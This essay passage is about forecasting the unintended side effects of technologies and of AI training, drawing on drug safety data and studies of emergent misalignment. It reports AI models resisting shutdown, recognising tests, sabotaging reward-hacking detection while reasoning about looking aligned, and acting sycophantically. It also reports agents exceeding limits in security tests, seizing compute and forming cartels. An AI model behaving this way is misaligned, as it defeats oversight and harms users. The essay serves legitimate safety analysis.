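The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool avoided some of these problems by studying a single technology. In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), he collected predictions people made about the telephone in its first decades and compared them with what happened.

Some forecasts about the telephone were very good. The best forecasters tended to combine technical knowledge with an analysis of who would pay for the service, as Alexander Graham Bell did in his 1878 letter to investors. Technical knowledge alone was not enough. Bell's rival Elisha Gray understood the telephone as well as anyone but thought it had little commercial value.

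Bell and his successors also had an unusual advantage because they were building the network whose future they were predicting. Their forecasts partly described their own plans. An outsider, or somebody predicting an effect no company intended, would probably have done worse.

The telephone's effects on society were harder to predict because it often had opposite effects at once. It helped companies put their offices in skyscrapers, because messengers would otherwise have filled the elevators. It also helped people and businesses move out of the city while staying in touch. Someone who foresaw both effects would still not have known whether cities would become more or less crowded, because that depended on which effect was larger.

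### What a drug trial can rule out

Drug regulators have better data on unexpected side effects than historians do, because regulators record the known side effects when they approve a drug and add new ones as they appear.

Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues (2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 through 2010. By February 2017, significant new safety problems had emerged with 71 of them (32%). According to Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval*, the FDA withdrew three drugs, added 61 boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a label) and issued 59 safety communications. That is 123 actions for 71 drugs, so many drugs had more than one. On average, the problems emerged four years after approval.

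The size of the trials explains much of this. Suppose that a drug causes liver failure in a share p of patients, and that a trial of n patients sees no cases. The chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. It falls to 5% when:

p ≈ 3/n

If none of the n patients in a trial has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If nobody among 3,000 patients has liver failure, the researchers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. A drug that causes liver failure in 1 in 10,000 patients has a 74% chance of causing no cases in such a trial. If ten million people then take it, about 1,000 of them will have liver failure.

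The Hospitalist reports that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If no patient in a trial of 1,000 has a given side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 333. Trials this short would also miss harms that take years to develop, however common they were.

The rule also assumes that doctors would recognize a side effect when they saw one. A drug that raises the annual risk of a heart attack from 1% to 1.2% causes 2 extra heart attacks a year for every 1,000 patients, but about 10 would happen without the drug, so the extra ones look like chance. A one-year trial would need about 43,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

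People sometimes wrongly use the upper limit as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that doctors reported only after approval. This can make a side effect look more common than it is.

The drug record shows that forecasters can predict how often surprises will occur, but not which drugs will cause them or what the problems will be. If the past rate holds, about a third of this year's new drugs will have a significant new safety problem within roughly a decade. The rate depends heavily on what counts as a problem. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020 (69%) had a later safety action, compared with Downing's 32%. But most of those actions were additions to the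 ordinary warnings on the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count. By their narrower definition, at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) had a problem.

### Why some surprises are unavoidable

The anthropologist Sander van der Leeuw has argued that surprises follow from the way people solve problems, as the physicist Mark Buchanan summarizes in The Guardian's *Why does technology create new problems for each one it solves?* (2025). People build a simplified model of the part of the world that seems relevant and use it to design a solution. The solution often works, but it also affects parts of the world that the model left out, in ways the designers did not foresee. Better fishing technology, for instance, fed more people and then wiped out fish populations.

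Buchanan calls this "something like a law of nature". Every usable model leaves something out, so a new technology will almost certainly have some unforeseen effect. But that effect may not matter. For example, a model of a bridge leaves out where pigeons will nest, which is rarely a problem for the engineers. Nor can anyone use this argument to predict what the effect will be, since anyone who knew would add it to the model.

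Waiting to see what side effects a technology has, instead of predicting them, has a drawback that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called Collingridge's dilemma. Henderson had described the second part of this problem in 1925, when he predicted that cars would come to depend on leaded fuel.

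The Collingridge dilemma is a tendency with exceptions. People knew early that lead was dangerous but did not act on it. They learned about the harm from CFCs late and still replaced them, partly because manufacturers found substitutes. Collingridge advised worrying less about forecasting and more about keeping decisions easy to reverse.

AI models vary a lot in how easily their side effects can be undone. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, but a company that has published a model's weights cannot take them back. Even a company that keeps its weights private can discover a problem too late, as OpenAI did when it found the source of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins after it had begun training the next model.

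### Guessing what training will do

AI developers can read the training data before they use it, an advantage Midgley did not have. Researchers have begun to test how well a reader can predict side effects from that data.

An early attempt to predict a side effect of AI training went badly. Before Betley and colleagues published their finding that training a model on insecure code makes it broadly misaligned, they surveyed experts, whose answers showed that the result was highly unexpected, according to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. Soligo and colleagues add in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that the survey was pre-registered, so nobody could have adjusted it afterward to make the experts look bad. But the result became famous because it was surprising, and experts may predict the effects of ordinary training runs much better.

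Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) have since released a much larger set of cases in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. It contains 6,575 small fine-tuning datasets that each look fairly ordinary but give a model one of eight unexpected behaviors, such as resisting shutdown, acting distressed or talking as if it lived in the nineteenth century.

Twenty-five machine learning researchers were asked to read some of the datasets and guess which of the eight behaviors each one would produce. Four failed an attention check. The other 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets.

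Many of the datasets turned out to produce more than one behavior. After the study was over, Ye and colleagues therefore decided to count a guess as correct if it named any behavior that the dataset produced. They also report the results under the original, stricter scoring, which accepts only the behavior that the dataset was included for:

| Scoring | Random guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
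| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any behavior the dataset produced | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the intended behavior | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The researchers did slightly better than chance, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than the researchers. But the figures in the top row overstate everyone's skill, because about 67% of the datasets made models more likely to resist shutdown. A person who gave that answer every time would have scored about 67% and beaten the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol benefited from this because it usually answered "resisting shutdown" when it missed the intended behavior. The stricter scoring better tests whether it could tell the datasets apart, and under that scoring it still got more than twice as many right as the researchers.

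The participants may not have done their best. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset, and in 65% of cases they looked at only the ten examples that the study showed by default, out of about 150. They had some idea of when they were guessing, since their accuracy rose with their stated confidence.

Ye and colleagues chose these datasets because their side effects are hard to guess, so the results probably understate how well people would do on typical training data. But the test was also easier than real life, because the participants knew that every dataset had a side effect and that it was one of eight, and a developer has no such list. When a frontier model had to come up with its own four guesses, none matched the actual behavior for 19% of the datasets in the collection.

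The datasets are also artificial and far smaller than those that companies use. Their effects are often modest, and some disappear when researchers repeat the training. But most carry over from one model to another. Ye and colleagues found the behaviors using a very small model, and 72% of the datasets also produced them in all five of the other models they tried, though only 53% of the most surprising datasets did. This matters because reading the data would be of little use for predicting effects that depended on the quirks of one model.

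### Forecasting a particular failure

Developers often want to know whether training will cause a specific problem, such as making a model more sycophantic. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 5,000 such questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure, then trained the models and measured what happened. They counted a failure only if it increased by a statistically significant amount and by more than it usually changes when the same model is trained on harmless data.

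Frontier models did poorly at predicting these failures. Chen and colleagues measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which the failure appeared than to one in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, and a perfect forecaster scores 1. The frontier models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models asked to predict the effects of training on themselves scored 0.45.

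Chen and colleagues built a forecaster that scored 0.80. It uses a language model to search the dataset for harmful patterns and rate how consistently they push toward a given failure. A second rating measures how strongly the data push toward misbehavior of any kind. A simple statistical formula combines these ratings with how often this type of failure appeared in earlier training runs and how often the model showed it before training. The formula relied mostly on the rating for misbehavior of any kind, which fits the earlier finding that bad behavior learned in narrow training tends to spread.

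The test was fairly demanding because it used the five most capable models and datasets that had played no part in building the forecaster. The forecaster even outperformed others that were given the results of training weaker models on the same data.

Part of the purpose-built forecaster's advantage came from giving sensible probabilities. Given the same four numbers, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well (0.785), but its probabilities were much worse. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the purpose-built forecaster. Failures appeared in about 22% of cases, so forecasting 22% every time would have scored about 0.17, better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

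GPT-5.6 Sol did well in Ye and colleagues' study but no better than chance when Chen and colleagues simply asked it for a forecast, perhaps because the tasks differed. Ye and colleagues told the model that there was a side effect and asked it to choose from a list, while Chen and colleagues named a failure and asked whether it would increase enough to count. A model might be able to identify which behavior a dataset encourages most without being able to predict whether the effect will pass a threshold. This is only a guess, because the two studies also used different data and measured behavior differently.

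Even with a score of 0.80, the forecaster was right only about 70% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of failures and non-failures. If it is equally accurate for both, then in 100 real cases, of which 22 are failures, it would catch about 15 failures, miss 7, and raise 23 false alarms. About six in ten of its warnings would be wrong. That error rate would be acceptable if each warning only led someone to recheck the data, but not if it led a company to discard the data.

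Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove harmful examples from a real dataset of conversations. Models trained on the cleaned data gave fewer misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, but in longer, open-ended conversations the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The forecaster was trained only on multiple-choice results, so it may be predicting something that matters less in practice. It has also been tested only on fine-tuning with datasets of 1,000 text examples, so its accuracy for reinforcement learning is unknown.

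### How large the effect will be

Forecasts of a side effect's size are worse than forecasts of its direction. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method that summarizes the training data as a pattern of internal activity and adds it to the untrained model to see how the model's answers change. This took about 10% to 27% of the computing time of the actual training in the reported cases. In one test, the method predicted that a model would name the panda as its favorite animal 23.2% of the time after training, but the real figure was 63.4%. Searching the data for suspicious words had predicted no change. The method would therefore have helped a developer detect the problem, but a developer who used it to judge whether the problem was tolerable would have underestimated it by a factor of almost three.

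The size of a side effect is hard to predict partly because it can depend on details that nobody would think to mention. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that training on a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately. The researchers then found that much of this effect came from a difference in answer length between the two sets of training data. After they evened out the lengths, the models could be made misaligned again.

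Side effects are somewhat easier to predict for activation steering, a way of changing a model's behavior without training it. Researchers find a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a behavior, such as politeness, and add it while the model is running. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering toward each of 67 behaviors affected the others in three open models. Side effects were common, and their size depended mainly on the target behavior. The researchers could forecast the direction of the side effects from the model's internal activity before steering.

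The side effects were often asymmetric, so steering toward one behavior might strongly affect another without the reverse being true. The breeder's formula does not allow this, because it multiplies the same numbers either way. Measured in standard deviations, selecting for growth changes health exactly as much as selecting equally hard for health changes growth. A single table of correlations between behaviors would therefore not be enough to predict what steering does.

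Li and colleagues predicted, with some success, which prompts would bring out misalignment most strongly, using the distance between each prompt and the training data. Part of that success may simply reflect how open-ended the prompts were. For three of the four datasets, the prompts closest to the training data also tended to be the most open-ended, and an open-ended question gives a model more room to say something harmful. The insecure code dataset did not show this pattern, so open-endedness cannot explain the whole result.

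### Forecasts between training and release

Once a company has trained a model, it can test the model instead of predicting its behavior from the training data, but it still has to predict how often the model will misbehave when millions of people use it. Ordinary safety tests are a poor guide to that rate, because they consist of unusually difficult situations and models can often recognize them as tests. A detector built on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the samples from each kind of standard test as tests, compared with only 5.4% of real conversations.

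Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried a different approach at OpenAI, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take real conversations between users and an earlier model, with identifying details removed, and delete everything after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. Because the conversations are a random sample of normal use, the share of bad replies is a direct forecast of the rate of bad replies after release.

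The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at what had happened after release, although they had improved the method in the meantime. Across several models, when the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where the researchers could compare the method with OpenAI's standard tests, the method was right 92% of the time and the tests were right 54% of the time.

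The forecasts of how often each misbehavior would occur were usually off by no more than a factor of two to five. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as though it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and they think they can reduce those differences.

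Williams and colleagues had expected their method to beat the simple assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but the two did about equally well overall. Their method was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 misbehaviors. These included 8 of the 11 whose rates had changed substantially and 3 of the 9 whose rates had not. The method is still useful because a company mostly wants to know about the large changes, but the company can't know in advance which rates will change.

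A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. By the rule of three, OpenAI would need to simulate about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Old conversations also contain no requests for things that the earlier model could not do, so simulations based on them can miss failures that involve new abilities.

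### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Counting 20 kinds of misbehavior can reveal only the side effects that someone thought to list. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, use a method that needs no list. They give the same prompts to a model before and after a change, then show about 20 pairs of answers to a language model, which describes how the two sets differ. One difference might be that the changed model apologizes more.

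Such descriptions are often wrong, because people and language models can see patterns that aren't there. The researchers therefore test each one by giving another language model the description and a new answer, and asking it to guess which version wrote the answer. They discard descriptions that don't help it guess better than chance. Because they test many descriptions at once, they also apply a statistical correction meant to keep false ones to about 5% of those that remain.

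To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to adopt each of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. The method identified the persona in every run, even though the prompts were about other subjects. The test was fairly easy, because they had chosen personas that show up clearly in writing and counted a run as a success if at least one of up to 35 descriptions was right. Still, on average, 65% of the prompt groups led to a correct description.

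Real changes to models were harder to detect than the planted personas, whose descriptions scored 0.94 on the scale where guessing scores 0.5. When Pope and colleagues compared a Llama model with a version trained on another model's reasoning, the descriptions scored about 0.74. For a model whose stored facts had been edited, they scored about 0.63, and only 41 of 135 passed the test. A difference that small may still matter, but a person reading a few answers would probably miss it.

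The method can find only differences that the prompts bring out. If all the prompts had been arithmetic problems, for example, it probably would not have revealed that a model trained on old bird names had started to describe the telegraph as a recent invention.

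## Whether the historical pattern supports expecting dangerous AI

Most known side effects of technology have been survivable, at least for humanity as a whole. Some people nevertheless see the record of surprises as a reason to expect dangerous AI. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. New technologies usually have side effects that nobody foresaw.
2. Developers give an AI system its goals through training, which has side effects too, so the system may end up with goals that nobody wanted.
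3. A capable system pursues an unwanted goal as competently as a wanted one.
4. Therefore, some side effects of AI could be catastrophic.

AI 2027, a forecast that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander helped write in 2025, describes such a catastrophe. In one of its endings, an AI far more capable than any person appears safe, cures most diseases and ends poverty. It then kills almost everyone because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has doubted such scenarios since 2018, reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) that Alexander has put the probability that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three.

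The conclusion of the numbered argument is only that a catastrophe is possible, which someone could accept while thinking the chance is one in a million.

### Which side effects people remember

The claim that new technologies usually have unforeseen side effects is well supported for drugs, because researchers have followed every new drug approved in a given period, including the uneventful ones. Most other examples are famous because something went wrong, while harmless side effects rarely get written about.

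People can greatly overestimate how often side effects are harmful if they remember the harmful ones better. Suppose that technologies have had 1,000 unforeseen side effects, of which 50 were harmful. If people remember one in five of the harmful ones and one in 100 of the others, they remember 10 harmful and about 10 harmless ones. About half of the side effects they remember are then harmful, although the true share is 5%.

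News coverage of AI also gives more attention to alarming events than to uneventful ones. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that safety concerns dominated public discussion in September 2026, after a security incident at Hugging Face and a researcher's resignation from Anthropic. Security tests that went as planned did not get the same attention. Researchers also have an incentive to report striking results, since a paper about a model that turns evil after learning to write bad code is more interesting than one about a model that becomes slightly more polite.

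But some harms also go uncounted. Leaded gasoline lowered children's intelligence for decades before anyone could measure the effect, and a slow harm with no obvious victims is easy to forget. So we can't assume that the true record of new technologies is better than the one we remember. We can be more confident that new technologies will surprise us than that the surprises will mostly be bad.

The record also contains no technology that wiped out humanity, but this is weak evidence of safety, because every surviving civilization would find the same thing, however lucky it was. If historians counted 1,000 major technologies, the rule of three would put the risk below about 0.3% for each. But the rule applies only if someone would have recorded the bad outcome, and no one would be left to record an extinction. Smaller disasters are better evidence, because people survive to count them. No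 technology has accidentally killed, say, a tenth of humanity, which does suggest that such accidents have been rare.

### Evolution and ice cream

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), give the best-known argument that AI training produces unwanted goals. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares training to natural selection. Natural selection favored humans who left more descendants, but it gave them desires for things that used to lead to descendants, such as sex and sugary, fatty food, rather than a desire for descendants above all else. Once people had the technology, they invented condoms and ice cream, which satisfy these desires without leading to more descendants.

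On this view, an AI system that performs well in training may likewise have acquired desires that just happened to work well there. Once it is capable enough to create new options, it may prefer some that nobody would have thought to rule out.

In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to know what people want, be indifferent to it, and kill them "as a side effect or stepping stone" in pursuing its own ends. They reject two popular versions of the danger. They don't expect AI to resent people for making it work without pay, because they see no reason to assume it would have human emotions. They also don't expect it to misunderstand its instructions, because a system that predicts the world well would know what its operators meant.

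In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope disputed the ice cream example. Our ancestors had no ice cream, so natural selection could not penalize a taste for it, but AI developers can penalize behavior they don't want.

Pope also pointed out that natural selection shaped human desires only indirectly. It acted on genes, which build a brain that learns from experience. People come to like ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding. Pope concluded that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions, which doesn't require a whole new way of building AI.

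This is a good objection to the analogy, but the advice is hard to follow. OpenAI rewarded both goblins and flattery by accident. A developer who could always recognize a bad action would have already solved much of the problem. Models will also face situations after release that did not come up in training, just as humans came to face ice cream. Most models stop learning from rewards once they are in use, so they are unlikely to acquire new preferences this way. But an existing preference could still lead them to do something new.

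### Dogs, chickens and tigers

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano says he thinks natural selection is a weak analogy for AI training, because people can deliberately shape training, and that animal breeding would be a better one. He expects that humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely turn out that way, at least within the range of behavior that humans show now. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding program carefully, he thinks it might not break down until abilities were far beyond today's.

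The farm animals partly support this. Breeders got the fast-growing chickens they wanted but damaged traits they had ignored, and Muir's hens killed each other far less once he selected whole groups. Breeding therefore suggests that AI developers will get roughly the behavior they measure, with some damage elsewhere that they can reduce once they know about it.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares dog breeding to gradient descent, the method that adjusts a model's weights during training. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and the exceptions are mostly breeds that people selected for aggression. Training also has two advantages over breeding. Breeders must wait for useful genetic variations to appear, while gradient descent adjusts every weight directly. A language model can also learn the concept of what its developers want, while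 dogs' genes encode no such concept.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out, as does the essay on breeding, that knowing what people want doesn't guarantee caring about it. The essay also admits that friendliness might not be enough, since a superintelligent dog might replace humanity with ideal owners who have more time for walks.

Comparing training to breeding may make training look safer than it is. A dog breeder starts with a dog, which limits how strange the result can be, but a language model has no such familiar starting point. Selection also controls only what affects the score. Tigers are bright orange, a color conspicuous to humans, because the deer they hunt can't distinguish it from green. Similarly, if a developer's tests don't detect some type of behavior, training can leave that behavior in place even when it would be obvious to anyone who looked in a different way.

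An animal also doesn't know that it is in a breeding program. But language models often recognize tests, and Anthropic's reward hacking experiment produced a model that reasoned about how to look aligned. If some foxes could work out that breeders were selecting for tameness, the breeders would end up with a mixture of tame foxes and foxes that only acted tame.

Another common argument for expecting unwanted goals is that a vast number of possible models would pass any given set of tests, and few of them have the goals developers want. Training does not pick among these models at random, which weakens the argument. It seems to favor simple rules. Given the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, a trained network is more likely to continue with 10 than with 37, although infinitely many formulas fit either answer. But the simplest rule may be the wrong one. "Say what the user likes to hear" is arguably simpler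 than "say what is true and useful", and GPT-4o moved toward the first rule.

Researchers have directly observed unwanted dispositions in both laboratory and commercial models, so the claim that training produces them doesn't depend on either analogy. The analogies matter for predicting how bad these dispositions will become in more capable systems, and they support different predictions. The breeding analogy seems better for today's training because developers, like breeders, choose what to reward and can change it when they notice a problem. Christiano himself draws only a tentative conclusion from it.

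### When a habit becomes a goal

The next step in the argument is that a capable system pursues an unwanted goal as competently as a wanted one. This seems right if the system really has the goal. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1989 Kasparov had called a computer champion ridiculous, partly because he thought a program would lack human intuition and imagination. Deep Blue searched through enormous numbers of positions for winning moves, without enjoying chess or wishing to prove itself. It would have searched just as well for losing moves if IBM had reversed the score.

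Most of the side effects of training that researchers have found are not goals in this sense. A model that mentions goblins is not pursuing any aim that involves them. A model that learned old bird names and describes the telegraph as new has a strange persona, but it is not working toward anything. Some of the models that became misaligned after fine-tuning also became incoherent, which makes a model worse at scheming.

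Other cases are more worrying. The model in Anthropic's reward hacking experiment sometimes sabotaged work on detecting reward hacking, which at least looks like pursuing a goal nobody gave it. The models that broke into real companies during security tests were pursuing their assigned goal recklessly. Recklessness can be dangerous even without an unwanted goal, so the argument would still work for some cases if "goal" were replaced with "disposition".

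Training may also sort dispositions in an unhelpful way, because it tends to remove those that make a model worse at its tasks and keep those that do not. The goblins, for example, survived because they did not lower the model's score. Any unwanted goals that remain after training are therefore likely to be ones that a model can hold while performing well.

### What the argument leaves out

Even if every premise is true, the argument doesn't say how likely a catastrophe is. That depends on several things that the history of technology barely addresses. The table gives two sets of invented probabilities, each conditional on the rows above it:

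| | Optimist | Pessimist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training leaves an unwanted disposition | 95% | 95% |
| The disposition amounts to a goal that guides plans | 30% | 80% |
| Pursuing the goal would be catastrophic if nobody intervened | 30% | 80% |
| Nobody corrects it in time | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of catastrophe | 0.9% | 30% |

The pessimist's answer falls within Alexander's range and the optimist's falls far below it, although they agree about the first row. The historical pattern is mostly evidence about that row. If both became certain that training has side effects, the optimist's answer would rise only to about 0.9% and the pessimist's to 32%. More historical examples like refrigerators and chickens would therefore do little to settle their disagreement.

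The calculation covers only one system, while the world will have many, and it leaves out catastrophes that involve no unwanted goal. But it shows why the debate has moved on to whether people would notice and correct a problem in time.

### Grace's objections

More than a decade ago, Katja Grace wrote an essay asking why we should expect to get the values of AI especially wrong, and gave several reasons for optimism. She used "values" to mean what a machine does, so a refrigerator values cooling its contents. She later worked at the research group AI Impacts, and Daniel Filan interviewed her about weak points in the case for AI catastrophe in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021).

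**People use devices where they know how the devices behave.** Every machine eventually does something its owner doesn't want. A toaster is useful only until the bread is brown, so toasters have a timer and very little power. An early self-driving car would have left the road at the first corner, so nobody used it on roads with corners. Grace thought it was a mistake to imagine a marvelous future machine and then assume people would use it where it was known to fail.

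This condition no longer holds for general-purpose AI. Companies sell the same model for writing code, giving medical advice and running errands on a computer, and nobody can list the situations in which it behaves well. Grace illustrated the fear she was answering with an AI that likes finding large prime numbers and hacks other computers to get more computing power. The agent that shut down a running service to free a graphics processor did something similar in a simulated test. Companies still restrict some uses, and those restrictions help when they work, but a configuration mistake removed the barrier in the security tests that reached real companies.

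**Side effects are rarely orders of magnitude larger than people expect.** Grace considered medicines, public policies and attempts to manage ecosystems, which all intervene in messy systems that nobody fully understands. These interventions often have broader and worse effects than planned, but she noted that changing the rules of the road, for example, does not accidentally cause a holocaust.

This still seems true of most side effects, including those of AI so far. But the word "rarely" matters when there are many chances. If one side effect in 100 is vastly larger than expected, then among 200 side effects the chance of at least one such surprise is:

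1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The damage that CFCs did to the ozone layer was one such surprise.

**Many side effects come from human reactions.** Grace pointed out that a policy to improve children's reading is more likely to change where parents want to live than to accidentally improve adults' reading. She thought such effects were less of a problem because people react in ways that serve their own goals. The rebound effect supports her view, because drivers who travel farther in efficient cars do so by choice.

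Her argument works less well when people's choices harm others, as when opioid users switched to heroin and the drug trade grew to supply them. It also works less well for bacteria that evolve resistance, since they have no human goals. In 2026 most reactions to AI still come from people, but AI agents also react to one another. In Andon Labs' simulated markets, they formed cartels. As agents handle more transactions, fewer of the reactions will reflect what any person wanted.

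**Gradual progress gives people time to correct mistakes.** Grace considered this the main point. Engineers usually improve a technology in small steps while the science catches up, so they can learn from similar earlier cases. She thought AI would be especially dangerous only if its abilities jumped suddenly, for instance because someone discovered a fundamental equation of intelligence, which she considered unlikely.

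Nobody has discovered such an equation. Progress has come through a series of models, each of which gave developers a chance to learn about the next. In that sense, her condition has held so far. But even small steps can come too quickly. Suppose the amount of work people entrust to AI doubles every six months. A fault that takes developers three months to find and fix would affect about 1.4 times as much work by the end of that period as at the start. A fault that takes five years, as it might for dairy breeders, would affect about 1,000 times as much.

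Christiano agrees with Grace that AI will improve gradually, and thinks researchers can learn a lot about alignment from experiments and failures. He still sees a good chance that AI will permanently disempower humanity. In his view, AI could go from doing a tiny share of the world's intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years. He also thinks companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so the market won't force them to solve it first. Unlike a bridge that collapses, a model with a hidden fault can make money until the fault causes problems.

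Grace herself has become more worried. In *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys* (2026), she argues that AI differs importantly from earlier technologies because it makes thinking plentiful, as farming did for food, and creates new agents whose values nobody knows. She thinks that either change alone probably wouldn't cause extinction, and that plentiful thinking by itself would be good. In her view, the danger comes from combining them, because the new agents may end up controlling most of the new thinking.

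Grace's essay does not revisit her old objections. But her new argument rests on how AI differs from earlier technologies, so it avoids much of the difficulty of inferring danger from their side effects. Those differences also make the reassuring parts of the historical record less relevant.

### Slow adoption and strong institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view of how far history applies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, because each stage of the process limits how fast change can happen. Researchers may invent a new method quickly, but companies then have to build products with it, and other organizations have to adopt those products and rearrange their work around them.

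If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society will have time to discover side effects. A hospital that tries an AI system on one ward can find the system's faults before other hospitals buy it. Narayanan and Kapoor also see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they reject scenarios in which its abilities suddenly take off. They favor making society resilient, so that it can absorb harms it failed to prevent. They argue that measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

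Slow adoption gives less protection once a product is already in wide use. The flattering version of GPT-4o reached ChatGPT's users within days, though OpenAI also withdrew it within days, which is some evidence that such problems can be corrected. But new versions spread at different speeds in hospitals than in chatbots. Institutions also don't always use the time they have, as the long delay in removing lead from gasoline shows.

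The argument has developed since 2025. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organization, STABL, and restated their position. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organizational change will determine how fast AI transforms society. They regard alignment as only one of many defenses and call resilience the most neglected.

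Kapoor and colleagues also criticize people who treat existing institutions as fixed. For example, AI might find promising drugs quickly, but the drugs might then wait years for clinical trials. Some people would conclude that AI won't change medicine much, whereas Kapoor and colleagues want to ask whether drug testing could become faster. This is a sensible question, but it complicates the reassurance that slow adoption offers. Clinical trials delay drugs partly to find their side effects, so a reform that removes the delay must still allow those effects to be found.

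*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that gradual effects at first would not show that AI will keep following the path of earlier technologies. This is true, but critics can't cite today's gradual progress as evidence for a later break either, so they need some other reason to expect one. The usual reason is that AI will begin to do AI research, and each improvement will speed up the next.

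### Discoveries that can't be undone

Correction works only if people survive the first mistake and can still respond to it. The physicist Michael Nielsen worries about cases where they can't. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he asks whether science will ever find a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple procedure that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen thinks people will probably discover one eventually if science continues under present institutions, and that superintelligent AI would make this happen sooner.

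Nielsen's main historical example is the atomic bomb. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, said it would never go off. Nielsen doesn't consider this a failure of imagination, because to anyone who has never heard of nuclear physics, it seems absurd that bringing two inert pieces of metal together could destroy a city. The possibility had always existed, but almost nobody suspected it until shortly before people could use it.

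Nuclear weapons are not a recipe for ruin, because they require rare materials and a large industry. Biology might offer an easier recipe. Nielsen mentions an experiment in which researchers trying to develop a contraceptive for mice made mousepox, a virus that infects mice, much more lethal. They had not foreseen this side effect.

Nielsen's worry applies even to an AI with the right goals. A perfectly obedient AI could help a doomsday cult find a recipe for ruin, and a well-meaning user might find one by accident. Better training would not remove the danger, because it comes from how much power the knowledge gives people.

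The normal-technology view has trouble with a recipe for ruin. Slow adoption protects society from harms that grow with the number of users, such as flattery or antibiotic resistance, but a recipe for ruin would need only one user. Hospitals might take 20 years to adopt a new method that a single laboratory misuses in the first month. Resilience could still help, because whether a discovery is ruinous depends partly on existing defenses. For example, a virus that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is already immune.

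Faster research matters even if it leaves the total number of dangerous discoveries the same. Suppose that each year of research at today's pace has a 0.1% chance of producing a recipe for ruin. Over a century, the chance is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

If AI made research ten times faster, the figure for a decade would be the same 9.5%, instead of about 1%. AI might speed up work on defenses just as much, but laws, factories and vaccination campaigns might not keep up. Nielsen expects AI to remove many of today's research bottlenecks and to run into new ones.

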